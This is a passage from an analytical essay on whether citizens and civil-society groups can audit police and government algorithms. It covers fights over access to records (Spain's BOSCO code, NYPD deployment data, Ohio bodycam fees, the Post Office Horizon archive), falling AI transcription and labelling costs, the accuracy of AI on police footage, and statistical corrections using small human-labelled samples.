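Finding every victim takes the most data. The judges identified 20 people whom police had stopped in low-level encounters without reporting the stops. That was enough to estimate that there were thousands more, but not to notify them. If a court wanted to notify or compensate everyone affected, somebody would have to search the whole archive, even if a ranking found half of the cases early.

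But many of the questions a resident would ask first do not need that much data. One or two thousand well-chosen cases can show whether a common failure affects 3% of people or 10%, whether supervisors catch it, and whether one kind of stop is much worse than another. Even a sample this size can be expensive if each case takes many hours to judge, as in Los Angeles.

A small sample also requires a complete list to draw from. Doherty and Chen's team could choose encounters at random because it had information about all 1.5 million recordings, including how officers had labelled them. If a police department picks the 1,100 recordings itself, the formula no longer applies, and handing over more would not fix that. No sample will include encounters where the officer never turned the camera on.

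## Getting the records: permission, secrecy and fees

A thousand well-chosen cases can answer many of the questions a resident would ask, but someone has to release them. The third premise of the pessimistic argument is that citizens and most civil society groups can't pay for, or can't obtain, what an audit needs. People may not know that a system exists, or the agency may refuse to release any records, charge more than they can afford, or attach conditions that make the records hard to use.

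### Finding out that a system exists

People must know a system exists before they can request its records. Civio, a Spanish non-profit newsroom, found AI tools in public healthcare by comparing contracts from several regions. It also reported on a facial recognition system for patients in Ceuta and Melilla that cost more than €700,000 and covered about 170,000 people. When Civio asked how much the police used VeriPol, a program for spotting false crime reports, it found that the police had stopped using the program in October 2024.

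Outsiders can find some systems through public contracts, if they have time to read them. If a department builds its own model, there may be no contract to find. Civio is campaigning for a mandatory national register of algorithms.

### Counting police cars in 25 million photographs

The New York Police Department does not publish figures on where it deploys its officers. Without them, arrest statistics are hard to interpret, because a neighbourhood with more officers will usually have more recorded crime even if its residents commit no more of it. Franchi, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting disparities in police deployments using dashcam data*, tried to reconstruct the missing figures from photographs. Nexar, which supplies dashboard cameras to Uber, Lyft and taxi drivers, provided 24,803,854 images of the city's streets taken between March and November 2020.

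Only about 1% of images showed a police vehicle, so the team picked images taken near police stations, where about 7% did. Paid annotators labelled 15,250 of these and found 1,088 with police vehicles. To get more examples, the team trained a first model, ran it on 450,000 other images and checked its most confident predictions by eye. The final training set had 9,449 images, about half of them with a police vehicle. Most of the paid labelling went into two random sets of 20,000 images, which the team used to choose and test the final model.

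The finished detector flagged 233,596 images. Some of these showed no police vehicle, and the detector missed others that did, so the team estimated the true share of images with police vehicles in each small area as

(share flagged × chance that a flagged image is right) + (share not flagged × chance that an unflagged image is wrong).

Suppose the detector flags 2% of an area's images. If 80% of the flagged images and 0.5% of the rest actually show a police vehicle, the corrected share is 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.005, or about 2.1%. This correction works only if the detector is equally reliable everywhere. The team found similar reliability in areas that differed by race, income and population density. The detector missed more vehicles near police stations, but adjusting for this made little difference to the main results.

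Gramercy had the most police vehicles of any neighbourhood, at 4.28 times the city average, while the neighbourhood with the fewest had 0.23 times the average, a nearly 20-fold gap. Gramercy has a major police training centre, so this gap probably exaggerates differences in patrolling. In residential zones, police levels were 8% above the city average for Black and Hispanic residents, 5% below it for white residents and 19% below it for Asian residents. Police levels in commercial zones were almost twice the city average.

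The team could not correct some biases. Drivers may have avoided protests, where many police gather, or found the roads closed. The images also leave out unmarked cars and officers on foot. The team tried to train a model to find officers on foot, but annotators kept confusing them with construction workers and cyclists in reflective vests.

Mehta (2023) reports in *The NYPD doesn’t report where it deploys police* that Franchi spent six months adjusting the model. The project also took terabytes of data and hundreds of hours of model training. Franchi and colleagues concluded that it was not "a realistic way for the average citizen to monitor the police". They want police to publish deployment totals by neighbourhood or demographic group, which Franchi told Mehta would make the exercise unnecessary. The NYPD did not answer Mehta's questions about why it withholds the data.

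The project was expensive more because of secrecy than because of the question it studied. If the department released a table of patrol hours by neighbourhood, a volunteer could make the same comparison in a spreadsheet, and the table could include officers on foot. The volunteer would have to trust the department's figures, but photographs like these would be a good way to check them.

### Seven years for a program's source code

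An outsider can challenge a refusal in court, but a government can make that very slow. The Spanish government built BOSCO, a program that decides who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. An electricity supplier enters the applicant's details and BOSCO returns an answer, but rejected applicants don't learn why. After hearing from people who believed that BOSCO had wrongly rejected them, Civio asked the ministry for the source code so it could check, according to the free-software group FSFE (2026).

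Civio complained to Spain's transparency council in November 2018. Three months later the council ruled that the ministry should release the program's specification and test results but could keep the code secret. Civio lost in court in 2021 and again on appeal in 2024. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court overturned all of these decisions and ordered the government to hand over the code (*Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*).

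The council had relied mainly on copyright. Civio's *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions* (2022) reports that the first court to hear the case also cited a danger to public security and national defence. The state submitted a report by a ministry IT official, who argued that an attacker could study the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach data on applicants' income, disabilities or history as victims of gender violence. The official also warned that attackers could use the ministry's systems to mine cryptocurrency, according to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024).

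The Supreme Court found that the state had described the security risks too vaguely, though it did not dismiss the security argument altogether. The judges noted that access to code can also make a program more secure, and that the government had published the code of its COVID contact-tracing app. They gave weight to the difficulty of detecting errors when rejected applicants received no reasons, and to the risk that automation could repeat an error across many applications. They considered a description of how BOSCO was supposed to work insufficient because it couldn't show whether the program followed the law.

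The judges weighed the interests in this one case, so other agencies can still argue that their programs are different. The court also left each side to pay its own legal costs, even though Civio had won. At the end of 2025 the government still had not delivered the code. Civio has counted 1,266 transparency rulings that Spanish public bodies failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) describes a €25,000 grant to help Civio document which agencies are resisting the BOSCO precedent and choose two or three to take to court.

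Civio could use the code to check BOSCO's rules against the law, but counting the people the program had wrongly refused would require the records of past applications.

### What police video costs

Ohio's governor signed a law in January 2025 that lets police charge for preparing video for release. The fee can be up to $75 per hour of video, with a limit of "seven hundred fifty dollars total", according to the text reproduced by Law Dork, a legal news site. Sources differ on what "total" covers. CBS News' *Lawmakers in Ohio approve charging up to $750* describes a cap on each request to each department, but a law firm's alert, Roetzel's *Public Records Language to Allow Police Departments to Charge* (2025), describes a cap on each video.

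Ohio police departments don't have to charge for video records, but some do. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Public Records Policy for Law Enforcement Video Records* (2025) commits one university's police force to charging its actual costs, up to the legal limits, from June 2025. In the small city of Port Clinton, the police department's *Fees for Video Record Requests (Pursuant to Ohio HB 315)* requires a $75 deposit for the first hour of video, with no reduction for shorter videos, so a five-minute clip would apparently cost as much as an hour.

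The Intercept (2025) reports that Arizona allows fees of up to $46 for each hour of video that police review, and Indiana up to $150 for each video. At those rates, an audit sample the size of the one in Los Angeles, with about 700 hours of footage in 1,800 recordings, could cost up to $32,200 in Arizona and $270,000 in Indiana.

| Maximum fee | Bill for 700 hours of video |
|---|---|
| Ohio, if the $750 cap covers the whole request | $750 |
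| Ohio, if the $750 cap applies to each video | $52,500 |
| Ohio, with no cap | $52,500 |
| Arizona | $32,200 |
| Indiana | $270,000 |

A cap on each video would save the requester nothing, because it would affect only recordings longer than ten hours and the requested ones average 23 minutes. The bill could therefore differ 70-fold depending on the meaning of one word in Ohio's law.

Even $52,500 is less than a tenth of what the Los Angeles team paid its annotators, so a well-funded university could probably afford it. A tenants' association could not, but it might not need 700 hours of recordings. If it accepted a margin of error of 5 percentage points, 385 recordings would be enough. At 23 minutes each, they would total about 150 hours and cost up to about $11,200 in Ohio without a cap. A small group might be able to raise that, though it would also need a list of recordings to sample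 from.

### Conditions attached to access

The Ohio Attorney General's *Model Public Records Policy on Production or Inspection of Video Records*, which police departments can adopt, allows a department to demand the whole estimated cost in advance and wait for the money before starting work. If the work costs more than expected, the department can bill the requester for the difference as long as it gives notice and the overrun is less than 20%. Requesters can inspect videos only during office hours.

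The policy also provides for departments to waive or reduce the fee when a video shows an officer killing or seriously injuring someone. This helps a family or a journalist looking into one such incident. An auditor requesting a random sample of ordinary stops would have to rely on a separate provision for videos of great public interest, and the department itself decides which videos qualify.

Agencies that grant access can also restrict what the auditor sees or takes away. In Los Angeles, the police kept the footage in their own building and withheld officers' names.

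### The Post Office's audit data

The British Post Office scandal is an older example of why it matters who controls the records. Sub-postmasters, who run local branches, used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often blamed the sub-postmasters, and sued or prosecuted many of them.

Fujitsu kept an archive of every transaction, and the Post Office could request extracts from it. Fujitsu told the public inquiry into the scandal that it had identified about 2,400 of these requests from November 2002 onwards (Patterson, 2023, *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*). The number of requests affected what the Post Office paid, through what a Fujitsu witness described as a "commercial charging mechanism" (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2024). In a 2008 email, a Post Office security manager wrote that volumes had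 risen far above the original agreement, and asked for a copy of the terms to help work out the costs (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025).

The Post Office therefore had a financial reason to request less data, even when the data might have helped someone it was accusing. It is harder to show that the charges left any particular sub-postmaster without evidence. The Post Office did request the data when it sued Lee Castleton over his branch's accounts, and Fujitsu sent it in November 2005.

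But the Post Office decided what to ask for, and Fujitsu sent the discs to the Post Office rather than to Castleton. Patterson says Fujitsu would not have known how much of the data the Post Office then passed on. The extracts listed details such as the user, time, product and value of each transaction. Fujitsu now says it cannot confirm that this data alone would have let a sub-postmaster tell whether Horizon was working properly.

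Access also depended on how long Fujitsu kept the records. Until January 2004, it kept audit data for only 18 months, and the Post Office requested Castleton's records after more than 18 months. If Fujitsu had not just extended the period to seven years, the archive might no longer have held them. When the inquiry asked for the original files behind one day of those records, Fujitsu could not find them.

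The most useful evidence was in Fujitsu's internal reports of faults. In the High Court's December 2019 judgment in *Bates v Post Office*, a group lawsuit by sub-postmasters, the judge called these reports "a very good means of getting at the truth". In one from 2006, a Fujitsu employee wrote that a problem had "been around for years" and affected several sites most weeks. The sub-postmasters got many such reports through the lawsuit. But Fujitsu disclosed another 5,000 error records only in September 2019, months after the trial had ended, and the judge had to decide the case without them.

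Even with unlimited money for computing, an accused sub-postmaster could not have freely obtained the evidence needed to check the system. The records that could show a fault belonged to the supplier, and access to the transaction archive had to go through the Post Office, which was making the accusation.

### How good the agencies' reasons are

Agencies that withhold records usually cite privacy, security, commercial secrets or staff time. How convincing these reasons are depends largely on what the outsider asked for.

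Privacy is a strong reason to withhold raw police video, but neighbourhood totals identify nobody, so it is a weak reason to withhold them. In New York, secrecy may have reduced privacy, because researchers who could have worked from a table of numbers used 25 million street photographs instead. Franchi and colleagues acknowledge that the bystanders in the photographs never agreed to take part.

The security risk of releasing records depends on how detailed and how recent they are. A live map of patrol cars would be useful to a burglar, but last year's totals for each neighbourhood would probably not be. Franchi and colleagues point out that American police already publish much more detailed data on stops, searches and arrests. The Spanish ministry's fears about BOSCO were more plausible, since the program connects to sensitive databases. But an agency could respond to a specific weakness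 by fixing it or by withholding the affected code.

The case for commercial secrecy is stronger when a private company owns the program, because a competitor could copy it. The Spanish government owned BOSCO and has no competitors in awarding its own energy discount. The appeal court was right that a public body can hold copyright, but holding copyright doesn't mean the public would be harmed if Civio read the code.

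Staff time is the most practical objection to releasing video. Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, defended the fees by saying that redacting footage is slow and that departments aren't paid for it, according to Eagle Country's *Ohio Governor Signs Bill Allowing Departments to Charge for Body Cam Footage*. Just watching 700 hours of footage once would take a full-time employee more than 17 weeks. If the requester paid only $750, taxpayers would cover nearly all of the cost, and the department would have a strong incentive to delay. This is a good argument for giving auditors something quicker to prepare, such as a table of decisions, when that would answer their question, but it doesn't justify refusing to provide the table.

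### Whether outsiders can do without the agency's data

Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2023) go further than the third premise in *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing*, writing that audits of government algorithms do not exist because nobody can conduct them without data that the agencies hold. Their main example is software that helps governments decide on visas and deportations.

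This is too strong as a general statement. The same paper mentions audits of policing algorithms, although it calls them uncommon. In 2019, six years before it won the right to the code, Civio revealed errors in BOSCO that kept eligible people from getting the discount, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. Civio had accounts from applicants and some of the ministry's documents, but not the code or a full table of decisions. More recently, Civio analysed 250 court decisions and built a simulator to explain a formula that Spanish prisons have used since 1993 when deciding on temporary leave.

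Civio could get that far partly because BOSCO applies fixed rules. If the program refuses a discount to someone who is legally entitled to it and whose details are correct, that one case is good evidence of a mistake that will affect everyone in the same position. A statistical model, by contrast, may wrongly flag some people in every group, so an auditor who wants to know whether it treats one group worse needs the results for many people from each.

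Outsiders can sometimes produce those results themselves. Urman and colleagues describe an American experiment from the early 1970s in which pairs of observers, posing as couples with the same background story, asked about advertised apartments. White pairs heard 80% of the time that an apartment was available, while minority pairs heard this less than half the time. Researchers have since sent employers matched fictional CVs, and in 2020 a US court ruled that creating fictitious accounts on job websites for this kind of research was not a crime. Submitting fictitious visa or benefit applications would be much riskier, since lying to the government on an official form is often illegal.

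So Urman and colleagues are probably close to right about visa algorithms. An outsider might collect stories from rejected applicants, but couldn't tell how often the algorithm makes mistakes or whether it makes more for some nationalities. Even for BOSCO, Civio could show that the program made errors, but not how many households had lost their discount.

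## Labelling and computing after the fall in AI prices

An outsider who obtains police footage still has to analyze it. In Los Angeles, annotators spent about 13,000 hours doing this, and their wages came to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Such costs are the main evidence for the claims that an audit takes a lot of annotation and compute, and that citizens can't pay for them. But AI models have become much cheaper since the Los Angeles team signed its agreement in 2022. An auditor can now have a model transcribe and label a 23-minute recording for about 12 cents. If these machine labels are good enough to replace human ones, an audit might avoid most of the annotation cost.

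### How fast prices are falling

The cost of reaching a given test score with an AI model has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Roodman and Bye work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. For five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess, they looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score at different dates. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

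The rate of decline varies widely around the average. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics, but only 7- to 10-fold for games. They fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by about 75-fold a year, and slow to about 4.7-fold two years later. The main data go back only to 2023 (Roodman 2026, *The plunging price of thought*). *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates, which range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice, and none of their tests involves working out what happened at a traffic stop.

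The small models an auditor might use for simple labelling have quickly become cheaper. Companies charge for them by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three quarters of a word. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest current model by roughly 80%, to 20 cents per million tokens of input (Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026)). By late September, it was charging 10 cents for the same amount of input to the model's successor, GPT-6 Luna.

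Transcription prices have fallen less. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed Whisper, a transcription model from 2022, at 0.6 cents a minute and a much newer model at 0.45 cents. Auditors can save more by changing supplier. The company Groq runs a faster version of Whisper for about a ninth of what OpenAI charges, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*.

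### The bill for 700 hours and for 100,000

One hypothetical collection of footage has 700 hours, like the Los Angeles sample, and another has 100,000 hours, about eight times what 814 London officers recorded in the year-long trial.

AssemblyAI charges 21 cents an hour for transcription, plus 2 cents for marking who is speaking, according to its own *Speech-to-text API pricing guide (2026)* (Foster, 2026). A language model then answers questions about each transcript. If people speak 150 words a minute, an hour of footage produces about 12,000 tokens of text. This estimate allows another 8,000 tokens an hour for the auditor's instructions and 5,000 for the model's answers and reasoning.

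Images take far more tokens. *OmniEye* lists one image a second in its settings, although its introduction gives a much higher figure of about a thousand images a minute. Google Cloud counts 258 tokens for an image and 25 for a second of sound in its live service, though it may count other requests differently. At one image a second, these rates imply about a million tokens for an hour of footage. A written description of what happens might add about 50,000 more.

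| Task | Model | 700 hours | 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription without speaker labels | Whisper Large v3 Turbo, run by Groq | $28 | $4,000 |
| Transcription with speaker labels | AssemblyAI-STT-3.7 | $161 | $23,000 |
| Labelling transcripts | GPT-6 Luna | $3 | $450 |
| Labelling transcripts | GPT-6 Sol | $63 | $9,000 |
| Labelling transcripts | GPT-6 Astra | $315 | $45,000 |
| Labelling images and sound | Gemini 3.8 Flash | $670 | $95,000 |
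| Labelling images and sound | Gemini 4 Neon | $2,660 | $381,000 |

These are list prices from September to November 2026, and they cover a single run. OpenAI and Google both halve the price of labelling for customers who can wait for their results.

An auditor could transcribe the whole Los Angeles-sized sample with speaker labels, then label it with the mid-priced GPT-6 Sol, for about $224. That is less than the Los Angeles team paid its annotators for a single stop. The auditor would test several sets of instructions before settling on one, but ten trial runs over every transcript would add only $630, bringing the total to about $854, which a tenants' association could afford.

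Processing the larger collection with the same two models would cost about $32,000, which a medium-sized charity or a university department with a modest grant could afford. Analysing the images as well would cost several times more, and the video would need about 230 terabytes of storage. An auditor with little money would do better to process all the transcripts and analyse the images for only a sample.

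So compute is no longer much of a barrier to an audit of ordinary size. It's less clear that labels bought this way can replace the ones people made in Los Angeles.

### When the choice of model decides the result

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used 18 language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with these labels and compared the conclusions with those that human labels supported. Even the best models' labels led to a wrong conclusion for about one hypothesis in three, and small models' labels did so for about half.

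The risk was greatest when the real effect was small. More accurate models reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The team also found that someone who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by trying a few models and rewording the instructions a few times. In an audit of police bias, a campaign group or the police department itself could keep rewording the instructions until it got the result it wanted.

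Honest auditors can also get wrong results, because a model may make more errors for some groups than for others. Suppose officers unlawfully search 4% of people in each of two groups. A model catches every unlawful search, but it also wrongly flags 3% of the other cases in one group and 5% in the other. The auditor would report rates of 6.9% and 8.8%, a gap of about two points, when the true rates are equal. This could easily happen with police footage, since, as Mustafa and Husain point out, speech recognition makes more errors for some groups of speakers.

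### Tests on police footage

Police recordings are full of sirens, wind and people talking over each other. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (Srbinovska, Srbinovska et al., 2025) describes a test of free, openly available tools on 1,878 hours of such recordings from Rochester, New York. Officials had released the 1,225 videos in response to public records requests, and faces had already been blurred and private details removed. This wasn't an outside audit, because the team included a member of the police department's staff and a federal grant to the city paid for the work. But an outsider could have requested the same videos and used the same tools.

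The tools first separated the voices in each recording, then transcribed them and summarised the conversation. They did reasonably well on routine traffic stops, but when several people shouted at once, the tools mixed up speakers, repeated phrases and missed important details. They also often began to confuse speakers in recordings longer than about half an hour. They captured officers better than civilians because the officer wears the microphone, which makes it harder for an auditor to check what a driver said, such as whether the driver agreed to a search.

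The team compared two versions of Whisper on 20 recordings. About 40% of the words in one version's transcripts did not appear in the other's, and about 34% were missing in the reverse comparison. The team had no human transcripts to check against, so it could measure how much the versions disagreed but could not tell which was right. It decided that people would have to check and correct the transcripts.

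Newer models transcribe speech more accurately. Mustafa and Husain tested four AI systems on 27 published recordings from British police, totalling 118 minutes. The systems got between 5.7% and 13.7% of words wrong, far fewer than the automatic transcripts in the New York study, though the footage was different. Each system also had to list the events in a recording, using 16 categories such as handcuffing or Taser use, and say whether an officer or a member of the public was speaking. A separate AI model then compared each reported event with the video and sound.

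| System | Reported events that the footage did not support | Utterances not credited to the right speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's own combination of models | 13.6% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 29.5% | 47.6% |

Even the best system invented or misdescribed roughly one event in seven. All four did worst on the recordings with the most shouting or crowd noise, which are also the ones an auditor investigating the use of force would most want to understand. If an auditor used one of these systems to count how often officers restrained people, the count would depend heavily on which one they chose.

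The figures come from only 27 recordings, and the set is unusual. News outlets had published 24 of them, often because something serious had happened, and had edited some. The models' training data may have included news coverage of the incidents, which would make the models look better than they are. But an auditor's random sample would contain more quiet encounters, which might be easier for the models.

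The model that did the checking was more reliable, but its task was easier than that of the systems it checked, since it only had to compare one short claim with the recording. Two people labelled 100 of the reported events without seeing the model's results, which matched the labels they settled on in 96 cases. Only 25 of the 100 events lacked support in the footage, and the model wrongly accepted one of them. With so few cases, the true rate of such errors could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 20%.

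### Footage that can't leave the building

OmniEye, which researchers built with Rochester's police, analyses footage without sending it to an outside company. It uses an openly available model, Gemma 4 12B, that fits on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. OmniEye cuts each recording into 30-second clips, describes and transcribes each one, and scores it for how unusual it is. It also sorts the clips into three categories ("Boring", "Could be interesting" and "Must absolutely watch").

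The team drew a random sample of 1,000 recordings, spread across the years, from more than 90,000 and processed nearly all of the sample. Two trained annotators then reviewed the same 500 clips without seeing the system's output. One judged that 278 deserved a review, and the other 59. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.171. The kappa between the system and the first annotator was somewhat higher, at 0.290.

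The annotators differed mostly in how readily they picked clips. The first annotator picked 56 of the 59 clips that the second picked. This is why the system was more useful for ranking clips than for sorting them into groups. The first annotator gave a high priority to 18% of all the clips, but to 60% of the 25 that the system scored as most unusual. A reviewer with only an hour would do much better starting with those 25 than picking clips at random.

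A reviewer who skipped every clip in the "Boring" category would have missed 147 of the 278 clips that the first annotator thought worth reviewing, and 42 of the 90 that she gave a high priority. *OmniEye* therefore recommends using the categories only to decide which clips to watch first.

### Correcting the machine with a few human labels

An auditor can get a trustworthy estimate from untrustworthy labels by measuring how wrong they are. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) call their method for doing this prediction-powered inference. The auditor has a model label every case and has people label a random sample. The estimate is then

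machine's average over all cases + average of (human label − machine label) over the sample.

The second part corrects the first. If the machine flags too many cases in the sample, it presumably flags too many everywhere, so the auditor subtracts the excess.

Suppose an auditor has 100,000 cases, and people label 500 of them, finding 20 failures, or 4%. The machine disagrees with the people on 19 of the 500, raising 15 false alarms and missing four failures. It therefore flags 31 cases instead of 20, which overstates the failure rate by 2.2 percentage points. If it flags 6.1% of all 100,000 cases, the corrected estimate is 6.1 − 2.2, or 3.9%.

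The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, comes from

√(variance of machine labels ÷ 100,000 + variance of the human–machine differences ÷ 500).

The first term is tiny because there are so many machine labels. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the second term, which depends on how often the machine and human labels differ.

| Labels used | Standard error | Human labels that would do as well alone |
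|---|---|---|
| 500 human labels only | 0.88 points | 500 |
| The same 500, plus a machine that disagrees on 19 | 0.87 points | about 510 |
| The same 500, plus a machine that disagrees on 5 (4 false alarms, 1 miss) | 0.45 points | about 1,890 |

An extra 100,000 labels are equivalent to about ten human labels with the first machine and nearly 1,400 with the second. The second machine would save about 530 hours of viewing if each case involved 23 minutes of footage.

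Failures are rare, so a machine that never flagged anything would match human labels 96% of the time. The first machine's labels match them 96.2% of the time, which is barely better. Machine labels have to be very accurate to save much human work on a rare failure.

Adding labels from a less accurate model can make an estimate less precise. The New York models that separated unreported stops from true low-level encounters were right 72.9% of the time in a test with equal numbers of each. If they erred equally often on both kinds, and 3% of encounters contained an unreported stop, adding their labels to 500 human ones would raise the standard error of the estimated share from about 0.8 percentage points to 2. The models were useful for deciding which recordings to review first, but an auditor estimating how common unreported stops were would do better to use the human labels alone.

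A refinement called PPI++, by Angelopoulos and two colleagues, partly remedies this by giving the machine's labels less than full weight, depending on how well they track the human ones. In the example with 19 disagreements, the best weight is about one half, which lowers the standard error to 0.69 points. The machine labels are then worth about 320 human ones. A mediocre model can therefore help an auditor who knows how much weight to give its labels, though much less than an accurate model would.

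Cheap AI can't meet two of the method's requirements. People must label a random sample, so the auditor still needs a full list of cases to draw from. To compare two groups, the auditor also needs enough human labels in each group to correct the machine's errors separately. A single correction for everyone would not remove the imaginary gap created by the uneven false alarms described earlier.

### What the human part now costs

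One person would need about 190 hours to watch 500 recordings of 23 minutes each. At the $17.28 to $30 an hour that the Los Angeles team paid, the wages would come to between $3,300 and $5,800, a small fraction of the Los Angeles wage bill. Volunteers could do some of the work. This much labelling would be enough for a simple factual question, such as whether officers searched the driver, but the estimate excludes the cost of training annotators and checking their work.

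An audit costs more when the auditor needs a legal opinion. Retired judges like those in the New York review presumably cost more than $30 an hour.

Cheap processing can also create more work for people. OmniEye put 3.5% of its clips in the "Must absolutely watch" category. At that rate, 100,000 hours of footage would produce about 500,000 such clips, which would take 4,200 hours to watch once, or about two years of full-time work. At the Los Angeles rates, that would cost between $73,000 and $126,000, more than the $68,000 needed to transcribe all the footage with speaker labels and have GPT-6 Astra label the transcripts. Mustafa and Husain think people should check every AI-generated claim that ends up in an official record, but they did not measure how long this would take. Checking a sample is enough to estimate a rate, but an auditor who accuses a particular officer has to check the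 whole case.

### What cheaper AI does not remove

The prices in the table are for services that run on a company's computers. Police departments often forbid using such services, so the auditor may have to use whatever equipment the department allows in the building, which could be slow. On a 16-gigabyte card, OmniEye's model wrote about nine tokens a second before the team made the system about 1.5 times as fast. If each clip needs 600 tokens of description, one card would take more than seven weeks to process 700 hours of footage and about 20 years to process 100,000 hours. Adding cards speeds this up in proportion. A public computing programme might lend them, but the police would have to let the footage go to the programme's computers or let the cards be installed in the department's building.

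Such rules also limit the choice of model. Of the three general-purpose models in the British test, only Nemotron could run on an agency's own machines, and it had the highest share of unsupported events. Under Rochester's rules, the OmniEye team could get permission for only two annotators, which is too few to tell whether their disagreement was typical.

Someone who has obtained redacted videos through a records request can generally process them wherever they like, but getting the videos can now cost far more than the computing. Transcribing the 1,878 hours from Rochester at AssemblyAI's prices would cost about $430. Ohio police could charge up to $141,000 to prepare the same number of hours for release, unless the state's $750 cap applies to the whole request.

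Cheaper models don't settle disagreements about what counts as a failure either. When the OmniEye team showed two recordings to a few police reviewers, those thinking about tactics said the recordings had nothing in common, while those thinking about procedure saw two traffic stops in which the driver at first refused to get out. The Los Angeles annotators disagreed about respect in much the same way. Prediction-powered inference can't resolve such disagreements because it treats the human labels as correct. In the Rochester sample, it would have estimated the share of clips worth reviewing at about 56% from one annotator's labels and about 12% from the other's.

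An auditor also has to defend the findings. If a police department disputes a result, a court or a newspaper will want to know how the auditor reached it. Mustafa and Husain list what a person must know to challenge a claim that an AI model produced: that a model produced it, which part of the footage it rests on, which version of the model the analyst used, what the model's full output was, and how often the model errs in similar conditions. An outside auditor would be wise to record all of this from the start.

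OmniEye automates some of that record-keeping. It links each clip's record to the previous one with a kind of digital fingerprint, so altering a record later leaves a visible break in the chain. It also logs every human correction under the reviewer's name, and when it answers a question, it can cite a clip only after analysing it again for that question. These features would be just as useful to a civil liberties group as to the police, but such a group would have to build its own version because the team offers the code only to verified law enforcement and public safety agencies.

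Finally, auditors who rent commercial models depend on companies that change them often. AssemblyAI began retiring one of its transcription models on 17 November 2026, according to Foster, and on 8 December it will move existing customers who haven't specified a model to the replacement. If an auditor repeats last year's audit and finds fewer failures, the police may have improved, or the new model may transcribe speech differently. The auditor can check by running last year's recordings through the new model, if their agreement with the police let them keep the recordings.

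Prices can also rise. The price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double when Google's introductory rate ends on 31 December 2026, which would raise the cost of analysing 100,000 hours of images and sound from about $95,000 to $190,000. OpenAI no longer accepts new users for its model customisation service, so a group that wanted to train a model on its own annotators' labels, as the Los Angeles team did, would have to do so elsewhere.

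A model that anyone can download avoids most of these problems, because the auditor can keep a copy and run the same version for years. Such models used to be much weaker than commercial ones. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best downloadable models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models. An auditor who chose one would give up some accuracy and would need someone to set it up and keep it running.

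## Who can carry out large audits today

In November 2024, the newsrooms Lighthouse Reports and Svenska Dagbladet reported that a model Sweden's social insurance agency used to find benefit fraud was disproportionately flagging some groups. The country's data protection authority took up the case in June 2025, and the agency has since suspended the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The authority had legal powers over the agency that the newsrooms lacked, but it got involved only after they had published their analysis.

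The fourth premise of the pessimistic argument is that only a few bodies have the capacity to audit, and many of them depend on the body they audit. Testing this premise requires distinguishing capacity from legal authority and independence. Legal authority is the right to demand records or order changes. An auditor is independent if the audited body can't dismiss it, stop paying it or deny it access. Capacity includes access to records, which an auditor can get by right or by permission. An agency can withdraw permission, so a rich university with no formal tie to the police may still depend on them for access.

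| Auditor | Capacity | Legal authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's own staff | Have the records, but often too few people to review them | Internal only, and managers can overrule them | None |
| Vendors | Have software, and the records the agency gives them | Whatever the contract allows | Low, since the agency is the customer |
| Court monitors | High, for one agency | Strong, from the court's orders | High |
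| National audit offices | Money and staff, but few AI specialists | Strong right to records, weak power to order changes | High |
| Universities | High skill and some money, but access only by permission | Little | High on paper, lower when they need the agency's data |
| Newsrooms | High in a few, low in most | Records requests | High |
| Advocacy groups | Varies, and often weaker on statistics | Records requests and lawsuits | High |
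| Individuals | Low | Records requests and complaints | High |

These ratings are rough, but only court monitors and national audit offices do well in all three columns, and a court monitor exists only where a court has appointed one.

### What surveys of auditors show

For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Sasha Costanza-Chock and two colleagues listed 438 people at 189 organisations who audited AI systems or did closely related work. Their survey drew 152 respondents, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit. Of those 56, 12 had audited their own employer's systems, 16 had worked as contractors and 11 had no contract with the audited body. By contrast, 65 respondents called themselves advocates.

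The auditors ranked organisations' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of an audit as the two biggest barriers. No in-house auditor reported lacking access to the data or technical details they needed, while 58% of contractors and 50% of independent auditors did. Each of those percentages represents fewer than ten people, so the difference between contractors and independent auditors means little. The contrast with in-house auditors is more believable, because it is large and in-house auditors work for the organisation that holds the data.

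Even with their access, in-house auditors did not have much influence. Across all types of auditor, 80% had recommended changes that the audited body never made. The public also saw little of their work. When the team asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only four linked to any results.

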